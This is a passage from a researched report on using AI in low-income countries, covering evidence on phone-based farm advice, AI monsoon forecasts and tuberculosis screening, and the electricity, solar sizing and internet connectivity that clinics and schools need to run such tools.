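Schindler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Touza and others on NDEMRI, an AI system that sends farming advice by text message. Over one season, farmers who used it had crop yields 16.6 percent higher, and farm incomes 23 percent higher, than a matched control group. The researchers chose non-users who looked similar to users in their data, but the two groups may still have differed in ways the data did not cover, such as ambition or help from relatives. Heavy users gained more, which might mean that the advice works, or that keen farmers both read more messages and farm better.

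The farmers gained by adopting better practices, so they also needed the money, supplies and labour to act on the advice. Schindler and colleagues report that in trials in five African countries, digital advice raised yields by up to 15 percent on its own and by 20 to 30 percent when farmers also had complementary inputs.

Other comparisons without random assignment also show large effects. *Evaluating iSAT climate-informed agro-advisories for farm decisions and system performance* covers recorded voice advice in local languages in 18 Senegalese villages. Millet yields there were 41 percent higher and groundnut yields 21 percent higher than among matched farmers elsewhere. Users of iSDA's Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not use it. The World Bank warns that farmers who sign up for such services may be better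 managers to begin with.

Randomised trials deal with this problem by choosing at random who gets the advice, and they have tended to find smaller effects. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from six text-message programmes that covered 128,000 farmers in East Africa. The messages multiplied the odds that a farmer adopted a recommended practice by 1.22. If 30 farmers in 100 would have adopted it anyway, the messages raise the number to about 34. Repeating messages increased the effect, but adding detail did not. This raises doubts about AI, which supporters value largely because it can tailor advice to each farm. However, farmers in these programmes could not converse with a chatbot, so personal advice may still help more.

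Results can also fail to repeat. *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2019) found that text messages raised Kenyan sugar cane yields by 11.5 percent, mostly among farmers with no training in agronomy. A second trial of the same messages found no significant effect.

The largest service tested in a randomised trial is Ama Krushi, a free phone service in the Indian state of Odisha that now serves more than 7 million farmers. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) reports a trial that randomised access among 13,675 rice farmers. Those with access harvested modestly more and were much less likely to lose their crop, apparently mainly in places hit by certain kinds of bad weather. Farmers reported their own harvests, and attempts to check yields by satellite ran into difficulties, according to Precision Development's *Customized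 digital advice can help farmers reduce crop loss*. Only 17 percent of the farmers in the trial were women. Odisha launched the service in 2018 and added AI later, so the trial is better evidence for advice by phone than for AI.

Small effects can justify the spending because phone advice is cheap. The World Bank puts the yearly cost of advice at $30 to $35 per farmer in person, about $3.50 through group video screenings, and as little as $0.15 by phone. At 15 cents, an extra dollar's worth of rice is worth more than six times the cost of the advice. The World Bank estimates that Ama Krushi produces $9 to $15 in benefits for every dollar spent.

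Chatbots can make up answers, a risk that checked, pre-written messages largely avoid. A wrong pesticide dose can ruin a crop or poison the farmer. The World Bank recommends basing answers on trusted local sources, trying to provoke dangerous replies before launch, and having people check difficult questions.

Farmers may also need a person to help them act on the advice. *Information delivery in times of crisis* (Goeb, Maredia and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Myanmar of text messages about the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize, with and without support from a local lead farmer. Both versions improved farmers' knowledge, but there were signs that those with a lead farmer used pesticides more effectively.

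### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

India's monsoon forecasts take a lot of computing to produce, but people can receive them as text messages. Farmers in much of India sow when the rains begin. If they mistake an early shower for the monsoon, the seedlings can die and the farmers have to buy seed again, as the plant scientist Arun Shanker explains in *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*.

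For the 2025 season, India's agriculture ministry asked an international team to find a better forecast. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the team compared several models and found that two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, predicted the monsoon best. It then combined them with Indian rainfall records, which Agri Times (2026) says go back 125 years. The ministry sent weekly updates by text message to 38 million farmers. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* says the forecast correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's progress north.

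An accurate forecast helps only if it changes what a farmer does. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment on monsoon forecasts in which farmers who learned the season would be longer than they expected planted more land and spent 34 percent more before the harvest, while those who learned it would be shorter cut back. Both responses may have been right, so an average across all farmers would hide much of the benefit. In the state of Maharashtra, however, text messages with weather and market news had no effect that researchers could detect.

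High estimates of the benefits of AI weather forecasts deserve some caution. The economist Michael Kremer expects the forecasts to bring farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends, but that is a projection. Kulkarni (2026), in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, reports a World Bank figure of savings of up to $560 for small farmers in that state, but this is a maximum, and planners need the average.

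The farmer needs only a basic phone and the ability to read, but the government needs long rainfall records, working phone numbers for millions of farmers and meteorologists who can run the models. A country with short or patchy records has less data to combine with the AI models and to test them against. The team also tested the wording with farmers, since a forecast expressed in probabilities is easy to misread. Farmers who receive a favourable forecast need cash or credit to buy extra seed.

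This approach now has outside funding to expand. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million in September to bring forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years. That is 20 cents per farmer a year, which has to cover both weather and crop-disease forecasts.

### Reading chest X-rays away from a hospital

AI can also take the place of an on-site specialist. Tuberculosis often shows on a chest X-ray, but low-income and lower-middle-income countries have the worst shortage of radiologists to read the X-rays. Schindler and colleagues count software that detects tuberculosis among the most advanced uses of AI in African health care. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted such software as an alternative to a human reader when screening people aged 15 and over.

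A small team can drive a battery-powered X-ray machine and a laptop to a village. Software gives each image a score for how much it looks like tuberculosis. Anyone who scores above a chosen threshold then coughs up a sample for a laboratory test to confirm or rule out the disease. If the software runs on the laptop, the team needs no internet connection to screen people.

The laboratory can easily become the bottleneck. Suppose a team screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, and the software flags 90 percent of those who are ill and 20 percent of those who are not. It flags 9 people with the disease and 198 without, so the laboratory has 207 samples to test. If it has supplies for only 100 and takes them in random order, it will confirm about 4 cases. More accurate software would help by sending fewer healthy people for testing, while a second X-ray machine would mostly add to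 the samples waiting to be tested.

The threshold is a local decision for the same reason. A lower threshold misses fewer sick people but sends more healthy people for a test, and the right setting depends on the X-ray machine, how common the disease is and what the laboratory can handle. The team also needs someone trained in X-ray safety, a way to recharge the equipment, a supplier who will repair it, and medicines for those who test positive.

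Cough Against TB, an app from the Indian nonprofit Wadhwani AI, screens for tuberculosis without an X-ray machine. It analyzes the sound of a person's cough on a phone, offline, and the World Bank says it correctly flagged 9 in 10 people who had the disease. A health service would also need to know the app's false-alarm rate before ordering laboratory supplies, because nearly everyone it screens will be healthy, and even a low rate could send many of them for tests.

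### Does small AI leave poor users with worse tools?

The World Bank argues that small AI reaches people whom the best systems miss, and that a model only has to be good enough for the task. Many of these users have no access to a better adviser. In a randomised trial in Ghana, the text-message mathematics tutor Rori raised scores by about the equivalent of a year of learning.

Critics can reply that people tend to call a tool "good enough" when somebody else has to use it. The World Bank itself says that small models fall furthest behind on complex and open-ended tasks. The best AI systems are increasingly useful for those tasks, such as working through a long piece of software or analysis, but they use a great deal of computing. Firms in poorer countries already lag most in sophisticated uses, such as automating whole workflows. If aid agencies and governments settle for simple tools such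 as leaf-recognition apps, that gap could grow.

This objection is strong against small models but much weaker against simple phones. Rori and Ask Viamo Anything both use large models in the cloud, and the monsoon forecast reaches a basic phone. A long task may even work better than a chat over a bad connection. A cooperative's manager could send one request, lose the signal for an hour while the model works in a data centre, and collect a short answer later.

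The greater obstacles are money and records. If a simple question costs a tenth of a cent and a long task costs a dollar, a budget of $5 per person a year buys 5,000 questions or five long tasks. The World Bank says the price of output as good as the first ChatGPT's fell from about $20 to a few cents in two years, but users who wait for prices to fall will always be some way behind those who can pay now. The model also cannot analyse the cooperative's accounts if they are in a paper ledger.

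How much that delay matters depends on the task. A two-year-old model is still useful if it identifies cassava disease correctly, but using one that misses a dangerous pregnancy is much harder to defend if a better one was available. This is why the World Bank wants a higher standard for high-stakes uses. Where the signal is intermittent, a clinic could keep a small model on the phone for emergencies and send difficult cases to a large one.

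The World Bank suggests that governments reward suppliers whose tools run offline and keep data in the country. Those are sensible aims, but a ministry that buys on those terms could be tied to a weak model for years. Its contract should also let it replace the model without buying new phones or starting again with a new supplier.

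## Supplying reliable electricity to clinics, schools and other sites

Even an AI tool that works offline needs electricity, and different equipment needs a different standard of supply. A site has access if it has any supply. The supply is reliable if it is on when people need it, and it is of good quality if the voltage and frequency stay within limits the equipment can tolerate.

A phone needs little more than access to electricity, because a few hours of power at any time of day will charge it. A router also needs reliability, because a one-minute cut can take it offline for several minutes while it restarts and reconnects. A local server needs both reliability and good power quality, because a sudden cut can corrupt its files and voltage that is too high or too low can damage its parts.

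Sensors at health facilities in three countries show how much these can differ (Vinci, Kwong and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings*).

| | Nigeria (93 facilities) | Democratic Republic of the Congo (25) | Kenya (210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage within 10 percent of the standard | 27% of readings | 74% | 87% |
| Power cuts per day | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
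| Median length of a cut | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

An access statistic would count all these facilities the same way. A small backup battery would keep a 12-watt router on through a power cut of median length in any of the three countries. In the Congo, however, a quarter of the cuts lasted more than 81 minutes, and in 81 minutes the router would use about 16 watt-hours and a 300-watt server about 405. In Nigeria, anyone installing a server should probably buy a voltage stabiliser first.

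Power cuts also interrupt the computer systems that AI tools depend on. *Assessing the feasibility of solar-powered digital health infrastructure*, a study of 12 Kenyan health facilities, found that outages interrupted electronic records at eight facilities and that five had no working backup. The sample is very small, but a tool built into the record system, like Penda's, would have stopped working at those eight during outages.

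In sub-Saharan Africa, 78 percent of firms have routine power outages. Schindler and colleagues put the average loss there at 8.4 percent of annual sales, compared with 5.2 percent worldwide. Under current conditions, AI might add 0.2 percent to the region's productivity. Sales and productivity are different measures, but many firms would clearly gain more from steady power than from AI.

### How many people and sites lack electricity

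In 2024, 655 million people had no electricity, 563 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the latest international count, ESMAP's *Access to Electricity*. ESMAP is the World Bank's energy assistance programme, and the count is a chapter of the annual report that tracks the United Nations energy goal. The world total fell by only 11.5 million in a year. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, the number of people without electricity rose from 376 million in 2010 to 447 million in 2024 because the population grew faster than the supply.

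The International Energy Agency has a higher count of people without electricity worldwide, 730 million, according to Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected*. The agency also found that the number in sub-Saharan Africa had risen, while ESMAP's chapter shows it roughly flat. The two world totals differ by more than six times the yearly change in ESMAP's total, so neither is precise enough to show whether access improved in a single year.

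Vinci and colleagues estimate that about 433 million people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries rely on health facilities with no electricity, and another 478 million on facilities where it is unreliable. In sub-Saharan Africa, at least 15 percent of health facilities have no electricity, and only half of hospitals have a reliable supply. The source of power also varies by country. According to *Achieving universal electrification of rural healthcare facilities in sub-Saharan Africa*, 77 percent of health centres in Kenya rely mainly on the national grid, while 51 percent in Niger rely on off-grid power.

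The figures for schools conflict. UKFIET, a British network for education and development, reports that about 30 percent of primary schools in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, compared with 70 percent worldwide, based on data from several years ago. The World Bank reports that 32 percent of the region's rural schools have no regular electricity, which would mean that most of them do. The two sources may cover different schools or define electricity differently. A ministry planning AI lessons should therefore survey its own schools before ordering equipment.

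### Four ways to supply a site

A site can connect to the national grid, join a mini-grid (a small network that serves one or a few villages), install its own solar panels and batteries, or run a generator.

| Option | Cost | Time to build | What it can run | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid extension | High for each kilometre of line, then usually low for each unit of power | Years, or weeks if a line is already close | Anything, while the grid is on | The utility maintains the line, and the site maintains any backup |
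| Mini-grid | High to build, usually with a subsidy | About a year once contracts are signed | A clinic, a school, homes and small workshops | A local operator, whom customers pay through their bills |
| Solar with batteries | High at the start, then low until the batteries wear out | Weeks or months | Only the equipment it was sized for | Cleaning, checks and new batteries |
| Diesel generator | Low at the start, then high for fuel | Days | Heavy equipment, up to the generator's rating | Fuel, oil and engine repairs |

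The choice between a grid connection and solar often depends on distance. If a power line costs $15,000 a kilometre and a solar system for a clinic costs $30,000, solar is cheaper when the clinic is more than two kilometres from the grid. A much longer line can be justified if it would also serve other customers. The wait for a connection matters too. Bright Simons of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI Africa writes in BusinessDay that the last stretch of local lines often takes another three to five years after the main transmission lines are up.

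Some places near the grid still have no power. In Burundi, Liberia and Rwanda, only 31 to 38 percent of households in communities with a grid have connected to it, according to ESMAP, because connection fees and indoor wiring cost too much. A school in such a community may need only an electrician and a few hundred dollars to connect.

Mini-grids suit a clinic with neighbours who also want to buy power. ESMAP estimates, largely from 2022 data, that more than 21,500 mini-grids serve nearly 48 million people. They can usually power appliances and small businesses as well as lights. However, they depend on public funds, which currently have to cover about 60 percent of the cost of connections.

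Fuel makes generators more expensive than they first appear. If a generator burns 0.4 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour and diesel costs $1.20 a litre, a clinic that uses 20 kilowatt-hours a day would spend about $3,500 a year on fuel alone. Vinci and colleagues report that solar power is now cheaper than diesel in most areas. A generator can still make sense as a backup for rare long outages or for a machine that briefly needs a lot of power. Many firms keep one despite the expense, including 65 percent of firms in Kenya and 63 percent in South Africa.

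### Working out the size of a solar system

Two formulas give a first estimate:

panel watts = watt-hours used per day ÷ (hours of full sun × system efficiency)

battery watt-hours = watt-hours used per day × days of storage ÷ usable share of the battery

"Hours of full sun" means the number of hours of noon-strength sunlight that would provide the same energy as a whole day's changing sunlight. Efficiency allows for losses to heat, dust, wiring and the battery. A site that uses 800 watt-hours a day, with 5 hours of full sun and 70 percent efficiency, needs 800 ÷ (5 × 0.7), or about 230 watts of panels. To store two days of electricity in a battery that can safely discharge 80 percent of its capacity, the site needs a battery capacity of 800 × 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2,000 watt-hours.

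Real equipment can use much less or much more than 800 watt-hours. An iPad's battery holds about 29 watt-hours, so fully charging four iPads takes about 140 watt-hours, allowing for charging losses. A small router with a 12-watt power supply uses at most 120 watt-hours in a ten-hour day. Starlink rates its Mini satellite terminal at 25 to 40 watts on average and its standard terminal at 75 to 100 watts. The table uses the top of each range and assumes that staff switch the terminal off after ten hours.

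| Equipment | Watt-hours per day | Panels (watts) | Battery (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tablets and a router | 260 | 75 | 650 |
| The same, with a Mini satellite terminal | 660 | 190 | 1,650 |
| The same, with a standard terminal instead | 1,260 | 360 | 3,150 |
| Tablets, router, Mini and a vaccine refrigerator | 1,360 | 390 | 3,400 |
| Tablets, router, Mini and a compact AI computer | 1,060 | 300 | 2,650 |
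| Tablets, router, Mini and a full AI server | 7,860 | 2,250 | 19,650 |

The refrigerator's 700 watt-hours a day is an assumption, and actual use depends on the model and the room temperature. Some vaccine refrigerators have their own solar panels and store cold in ice instead of storing electricity in a battery. A clinic with one of these can leave the refrigerator out of the calculation, and charging tablets cannot drain the refrigerator's power supply.

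The full server in the table draws 300 watts day and night, which makes the whole system about twelve times as large as one without it. The compact computer draws 40 watts for ten hours a day. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, for example, can be set to use between 15 and 60 watts and can run a small language model. A clinic that wants an offline assistant should check whether such a machine is good enough before paying for the many solar panels a full server needs.

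Leaving the Mini terminal on all night would add as much as 560 watt-hours a day, nearly doubling the load in the second row. A cheap timer to turn it off could save the clinic from buying a much bigger battery.

These formulas give the minimum. In a rainy season with 3.5 hours of full sun, the 800-watt-hour site would need about 330 watts of panels. It also needs spare panel capacity, because panels that only just cover daily use cannot recharge a battery drained by cloudy weather. With 25 percent more panels, the site would gain about 200 watt-hours on a sunny day, and refilling the 1,600 usable watt-hours would take eight such days.

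AI adds little to the electricity needs of a fully equipped clinic. Vinci and colleagues say a primary health facility might need up to about 20 kilowatt-hours a day for lighting, water, medical devices and other needs. By the same formulas, that takes about 5,700 watts of solar panels, and the tablets, router and small terminal account for only 3 percent of that capacity. The World Health Organization, UNICEF and the vaccine alliance Gavi used to supply solar panels mainly for refrigerators, but in a pilot that began in 2023, they are powering whole facilities at about 1,300 sites in Zambia, Uganda, Ethiopia and Pakistan.

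### Why solar systems stop working

Many clinics that received solar panels no longer get much power from them. In Malawi, a 2015 UN Foundation survey of more than 150 health facilities found that only 57 percent of solar systems worked, according to SolarAid (2022). In 2021, SolarAid, a charity that promotes solar power, and Mzuzu University surveyed 24 rural facilities and found that the system had failed or was underperforming at 21 of them. The two surveys do not prove that things got worse, because the second was small and covered one region, and its "underperforming" category includes systems that still produce some power.

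The battery is usually the first part to fail. It was the cause in most of SolarAid's cases, and the 75 off-grid solar companies and organisations that SolarAid (2024) surveyed also named it as the most likely point of failure. ESMAP's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a clinic in Munje, on the Kenyan coast, where the batteries stopped working after a few years. Staff complained to the ministries, but nobody replaced the batteries, and nurses later delivered a baby by the light of a phone.

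Extra equipment can wear out a battery early. If staff at the 800-watt-hour site plug in a television and start charging neighbours' phones, they might use another 400 watt-hours a day. The panels still supply 800, so the battery loses 400 a day and is empty after four days. From then on, the power goes off every evening. Running empty so often also shortens the life of a lead-acid battery. Staff may conclude that the panels are faulty, although the system is producing what its designer intended.

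Thieves also take panels, copper wiring and diesel. Vinci and colleagues warn that the risk is greatest in remote or insecure places, where spare parts are expensive and slow to arrive. The budget should therefore include a fence or a guard.

Most of these failures happen because there is no repair budget. ESMAP's *Sustainable Energy for Schools and Health Centers* (2026) says that donors and governments typically pay a contractor to design and install a system, then hand it over to the school or clinic. The contractor has no reason to return once the warranty ends, and the ministry rarely sets aside money for batteries. ESMAP calls this "install-and-forget" and considers it a bigger obstacle than the technology. It recommends paying companies to keep the power on over many years.

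A study from Uganda suggests that upkeep is still poor. MUWRP (2026), a health research partnership between Makerere University and the US military, surveyed 78 facilities. Only 27 maintained their solar systems on a schedule, 35 called for service only after a breakdown, and 16 did no maintenance. Facilities rated the reliability of systems installed by MUWRP at 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for other systems. This is weak evidence that MUWRP installs systems better, because it was assessing its own work and its systems may be newer.

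Spending on new systems is also low. ESMAP estimates that governments and donors spend about $120 million a year on solar power for schools and health centres, and that the sites best suited to it need $2.4 billion by 2030. If systems keep failing after a few years, a growing share of any new money will go towards replacing them.

### Mission 300

The largest current effort to extend electricity is Mission 300, which the World Bank and the African Development Bank launched in April 2024. It aims to connect 300 million people in Africa by 2030, with the World Bank responsible for 250 million and the African Development Bank for 50 million.

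Each participating government writes a national energy compact, a plan that sets out its reforms and the investments it needs. According to the World Bank's *FAQ*, 36 countries have written one. The two banks then lend for grid lines, mini-grids and solar systems, and try to attract private investors. They expect about half of the new connections to come from mini-grids and stand-alone solar. As of July 2026, development banks and other partners had pledged more than $50 billion, and the two banks had committed about $15 billion of their own money.

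In June 2026 the banks announced in the World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026) that more than 50 million people had been connected to electricity. They estimate this figure by multiplying the number of new household connections by the country's average household size, so 10 million connections in a country with five people per household would count as 50 million people. A connection counts if it provides at least four hours of power a day, which is Tier 1 on a scale that runs up to Tier 5. Lanterns and upgrades to existing connections do not count. The banks verify the results themselves, and independent agencies sometimes check a sample by phone or in person.

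Mission 300's count starts on 1 July 2023, nine months before its launch, and includes any project that the banks finance, regardless of age. Simons argues that the initiative has therefore relabelled connections that would have happened anyway. The banks credit it with connecting 7.5 million people in Tanzania, for example, but a World Bank programme approved in 2016 had made 1.585 million connections there by the end of 2024. At five people per connection, that programme alone would account for 7.9 million people. Simons also recalculated the African Development Bank's total from its published data and got 1.31 million people, compared with the 5.2 million reported on the bank's website.

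The banks replied in a policy brief, summarised in Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026), that large energy projects take years to deliver, so new projects alone could not reach 300 million people by 2030. Mission 300 is meant to speed up existing projects as well as start new ones. Andrew Herscowitz, who runs the Mission 300 Accelerator, a support team at the Rockefeller Foundation, said in Daily Maverick's *Mission 300 flips the switch for 50 million Africans* (2026) that the 50 million figure counts people who now have power, not projects that have only received money.

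These replies answer the suspicion that the connections are imaginary, but Simons does not claim that they are. The replies do not show how many people would have gained power without Mission 300, and the World Bank's FAQ does not explain the gap in the African Development Bank's data. Simons's Tanzanian example also has a weakness, because some of the 1.585 million connections were made before July 2023 and should not be counted.

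According to ESMAP's chapter, about 42 million people a year gained electricity in sub-Saharan Africa between 2022 and 2024. The banks' total of 50 million people over three years is about 17 million a year, so they could have reached it without any increase in the region's overall pace. Connections seem to be speeding up within the banks' own projects, but they will have to speed up far more to reach the other 250 million people by the end of 2030. That would take about 4.6 million people a month, more than three times the average so far.

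Critics also object to how little power some connections provide. Mail & Guardian's *Malawi's solar push bypasses its poorest* (2026) reports a study of 1,371 rural households in which the typical solar device produced 6 watts, just above the 5-watt threshold for Tier 1. With 5 hours of full sun and 70 percent efficiency, such a device would supply 21 watt-hours a day, enough to charge a phone but not to run a 12-watt router for two hours. Within a year, 28.6 percent of households with solar devices owned fewer of them, often because of faults or cost.

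An article on the development site NextBillion defends small systems because they already support tiny businesses, which provide most jobs in the region. These systems supply enough power for a farmer to use a phone-based AI service, but far too little for a school computer room. If a total combines the two kinds of connection, planners cannot tell from it which AI tools people could use.

Africa Confidential's *Electricity drive confronts financing gap* (2026) criticises Mission 300 for favouring governments that can attract finance over those whose people have the least access to electricity. The World Bank says it also works in countries without a compact, but this only partly answers the criticism because the Bank still needs an active project there. In Central Africa, the number of people without electricity rose by 34 million between 2010 and 2024.

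For anyone equipping clinics and schools, the main limitation of Mission 300's headline measure is that it covers only households. The banks finance power for public buildings but track it separately, so a country could do very well on the headline measure while its clinics still lack electricity.

### The end of Power Africa and the fall in solar prices

Mission 300 has to manage without Power Africa, a US programme that used to help prepare such projects. The United States launched it in 2013 and ran it mainly through its aid agency, USAID. It ended in early 2025, when the Trump administration dismantled the agency. Power Africa had paid for relatively little construction. Its advisers helped governments and companies draw up plans and contracts that lenders would accept, so its closure mainly removed expertise and small grants. It had also backed an alliance that planned to bring electricity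 and digital connections to 10,000 health facilities.

The Mission 300 Accelerator now does some of Power Africa's work with charitable money. Its head, Herscowitz, used to run Power Africa. It is hard to estimate how many fewer connections have been made because of Power Africa's closure, partly because it counted projects that others had financed. The same question of who should get credit applies to Mission 300. Public international finance for clean energy in the least developed countries had already dropped 11 percent in 2024, to $3.7 billion, according to a World Bank press release (2026).

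Cheaper solar panels have helped people who can afford their own. Solar installations in Africa rose 54 percent in 2025, the fastest growth of any region, according to African Business' *50 million a year need electricity access to reach Mission 300 goal* (2026). Many imported panels do not appear in official statistics, which suggests that homes and businesses are installing them on roofs without reporting them. Official figures may therefore understate how much power some districts have.

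Lower panel prices also mean that engineers should consider giving clinics more panels. Doubling the panels to 460 watts at the site that uses 800 watt-hours a day would produce about 480 watt-hours, or 60 percent of its daily use, even on a dark day with the equivalent of 1.5 hours of full sun. The battery would therefore empty much more slowly, and it would refill within two or three sunny days. Extra panels cannot repair a worn-out battery, but they can keep it from running empty so often.

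Poor households benefit much less. ESMAP's chapter estimates that only 22 percent of households without electricity can afford the monthly payments on even a basic solar home system, and the rest would need a subsidy. Investment in off-grid solar companies fell 30 percent in 2024, to $300 million, so firms that sell systems on instalments have less to lend to new customers.

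## Supplying affordable internet connections and devices

A clinic with steady power still needs a working network to get online. Most people in poor countries already live within range of a mobile signal. They more often lack a phone that can use it, or money for data, than the signal itself.

### From the undersea cable to the phone

When a nurse asks an AI service a question, the reply usually comes from a data centre overseas. It crosses the sea by cable, travels inland on fibre and reaches her phone by radio from a mobile tower. Each step can fail in a different way, and someone charges for it.

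| Step | Common failure | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea cable | An anchor, fishing gear or an undersea landslide breaks it | Internet providers pay the cable's owners for capacity |
| Landing station, and fibre across a neighbouring country if the user's country is landlocked | A power fault, or a break or dispute in the neighbouring country | Landing and transit fees |
| National fibre network | Road crews or thieves cut it | Providers rent capacity, and network owners pay for permission to dig |
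| Link from the fibre to the tower | Storms knock radio dishes out of line, or traffic exceeds capacity | Rent for fibre, or a fee for radio frequencies |
| Mobile tower | A power cut or an empty fuel tank | Operators pay for tower space, fuel and frequencies |
| Phone | No battery, no data credit, or a phone too old for the network | The user pays for the phone, the data and the taxes on both |

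The nurse sees only the last of these charges, but the price of her data bundle has to cover all of them, so a saving at one step may change the price very little. If international capacity accounts for a tenth of the cost of a bundle, a new undersea cable that halves the price of capacity lowers the total cost by 5 percent. The nurse benefits only if her operator passes the saving on, and it has little reason to do that without competitors.

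The same chain helps to locate a fault. If her phone shows no signal, the problem is probably at the tower. If local websites load but foreign ones do not, the problem is probably in the international link, which a new router will not fix.

### Why more towers would bring few people online

The coverage gap is the share of people who live outside the range of a mobile internet signal. The usage gap is the share who live within range but do not use mobile internet. GSMA (2026), the trade association of mobile operators, reports that 3.4 billion people do not use mobile internet on their own device, and that 3.1 billion of them have coverage. The usage gap is therefore about ten times as large as the coverage gap.

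The difference is also very large in Africa, where mobile broadband covers 92 percent of people but only 28 percent use it on their own devices, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026). If operators built enough towers to cover the remaining 8 percent, and the newly covered people went online at the same rate as those already covered, use would rise by only 2.4 percentage points. The increase would probably be smaller, because people in places without a signal tend to be poorer.

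TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that the share of Africans without mobile internet coverage fell from 41 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2024, while the share who had coverage but did not use it grew by nearly 20 points. Coverage therefore rose by 32 points and use by only about 12. The new users needed a signal, but a signal alone was not enough for most people.

The main reason is that 68 percent of people in the usage gap own no mobile phone of any kind, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). In its surveys, people most often gave the price of an internet-enabled phone as the barrier to going online. The GSMA represents mobile operators, who benefit when governments blame handset prices and taxes instead of the price of data, so its emphasis deserves some caution. But people without a phone cannot use a mobile network,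 whatever their reason for not having one.

Upgrading towers to 4G also does little for people who are already online until they replace phones that can't make full use of it. In sub-Saharan Africa, as many as 60 percent of mobile internet users have a feature phone (a basic phone with limited internet functions) or a smartphone that works only on older 3G networks.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, counts far fewer people as offline. ITU (2026) estimates that 2 billion people do not use the internet, and that 97 percent live within reach of at least a 3G network. The GSMA's count of non-users is higher partly because it includes people who go online with a borrowed phone, about 9 percent of the world's population, and those who go online only through a computer. The ITU's count is better for judging how many people have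 any access, while the GSMA's is closer to what a health ministry needs if it wants patients to use an app in private.

In low-income countries, 32 percent of people use the internet, and 5G networks reach only 4 percent of the population. The lack of 5G does little to hinder the use of AI, because 3G is fast enough for text questions. Towers are still worth building where a clinic or village has no signal, and extra capacity helps where the network becomes very slow every evening.

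### Choosing a connection for a clinic or school

A site outside mobile coverage, or one that needs a faster connection than a phone can provide, has four main options. The table gives typical speeds and delays, but a distant or crowded site may have much slower speeds and longer delays.

| | Speed (megabits per second) | Delay (milliseconds) | Price | Power at the site | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
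| Fibre | 100 to 1,000 or more | Under 20 | High to install, then low per gigabyte | 10 to 20 watts | An operator's licence and permission to dig |
| Mobile (4G) | 5 to 50 | 30 to 100 | Low to install, then a charge for data | 5 to 12 watts | The operator needs a licence for its frequencies |
| Fixed wireless, a radio link to an antenna on the building | 10 to 100 | 10 to 50 | An antenna, then usually a monthly fee | 10 to 20 watts | Licensed frequencies, or a band open to everyone |
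| Low-orbit satellite | 50 to 200 | 25 to 60 | A terminal costing a few hundred dollars, then a monthly fee | 25 to 100 watts | The government must let the company sell its service |

Delay is the time a signal takes to reach the network and return. Older satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, and a request and its reply cross that distance four times, which takes 0.48 seconds at 300,000 kilometres a second. For a satellite 550 kilometres up, the same four crossings take 0.007 seconds, although equipment on the ground adds to this. Half a second hardly matters for a typed question, since the model may take several seconds to write its answer, but it makes a spoken conversation awkward.

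The choice between fibre and satellite usually depends on the distance to the nearest line and the number of sites that would share the connection. Suppose fibre costs $10,000 a kilometre to lay and a clinic is 5 kilometres from the nearest line. Laying the fibre alone would cost $50,000, while a $400 satellite terminal with a $50 monthly fee would cost $3,400 over five years. About 15 sites would have to share the line before fibre became cheaper, though a small town might easily have that many.

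Satellite internet terminals need a clear view of the sky and draw more power than the alternatives, which can mean buying more solar panels. Customers in the same area share a satellite's capacity, so the service can slow down as more people sign up. Some governments also delay or refuse licences. But the World Bank reports that Bangladesh, Brazil, Nigeria and Rwanda have opened their markets to satellite companies such as Starlink, OneWeb and SpaceSail, which avoids some of the delay.

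Several sites can make a better connection affordable by ordering together. African Wireless Communications describes a pilot in Rwanda that began with 63 schools, most of them on mobile links of up to 5 megabits per second. Service improved and the cost fell after the programme combined demand in one district, which gave providers enough customers to justify fixed wireless and, in some places, fibre.

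### What a question costs in data, and a connection costs per pupil

The amount of data a question uses depends mainly on whether it includes sound or pictures. A text question and its answer might use 10 kilobytes, including what the app sends in the background. Compressed speech uses about 3 kilobytes a second, so a 20-second question with a 40-second spoken answer uses about 180 kilobytes.

| Request | Data used | Requests per gigabyte | Data for ten a day over 30 days |
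|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 kilobytes | 100,000 | 3 megabytes |
| Voice question and answer | 180 kilobytes | 5,600 | 54 megabytes |
| Photograph that the app has compressed | 300 kilobytes | 3,300 | 90 megabytes |
| Full-size photograph | 5 megabytes | 200 | 1.5 gigabytes |

According to the ITU, the average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries uses 3.4 gigabytes a month. Sending ten text questions a day would use about 0.1 percent of that, and sending ten full-size photographs a day would use 44 percent. Developers can therefore save users a lot of money by compressing photographs on the phone before sending them. They should also keep the app small, because a web page that loads 3 megabytes uses as much data each time as 300 text questions.

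Education Above All's *Giga* reports that Kyrgyzstan's government renegotiated its contracts and cut the price of a school connection from $50 to $28.50 a month, while the speed rose from 2 to 4 megabits per second. The cost per pupil depends on the school's size as well as its bill. In Botswana, a national programme connected 700 schools with 400,000 students, or about 570 per school. At that size, the Kyrgyz price works out at 5 cents per pupil a month, compared with 28.5 cents in a village school with 100 pupils.

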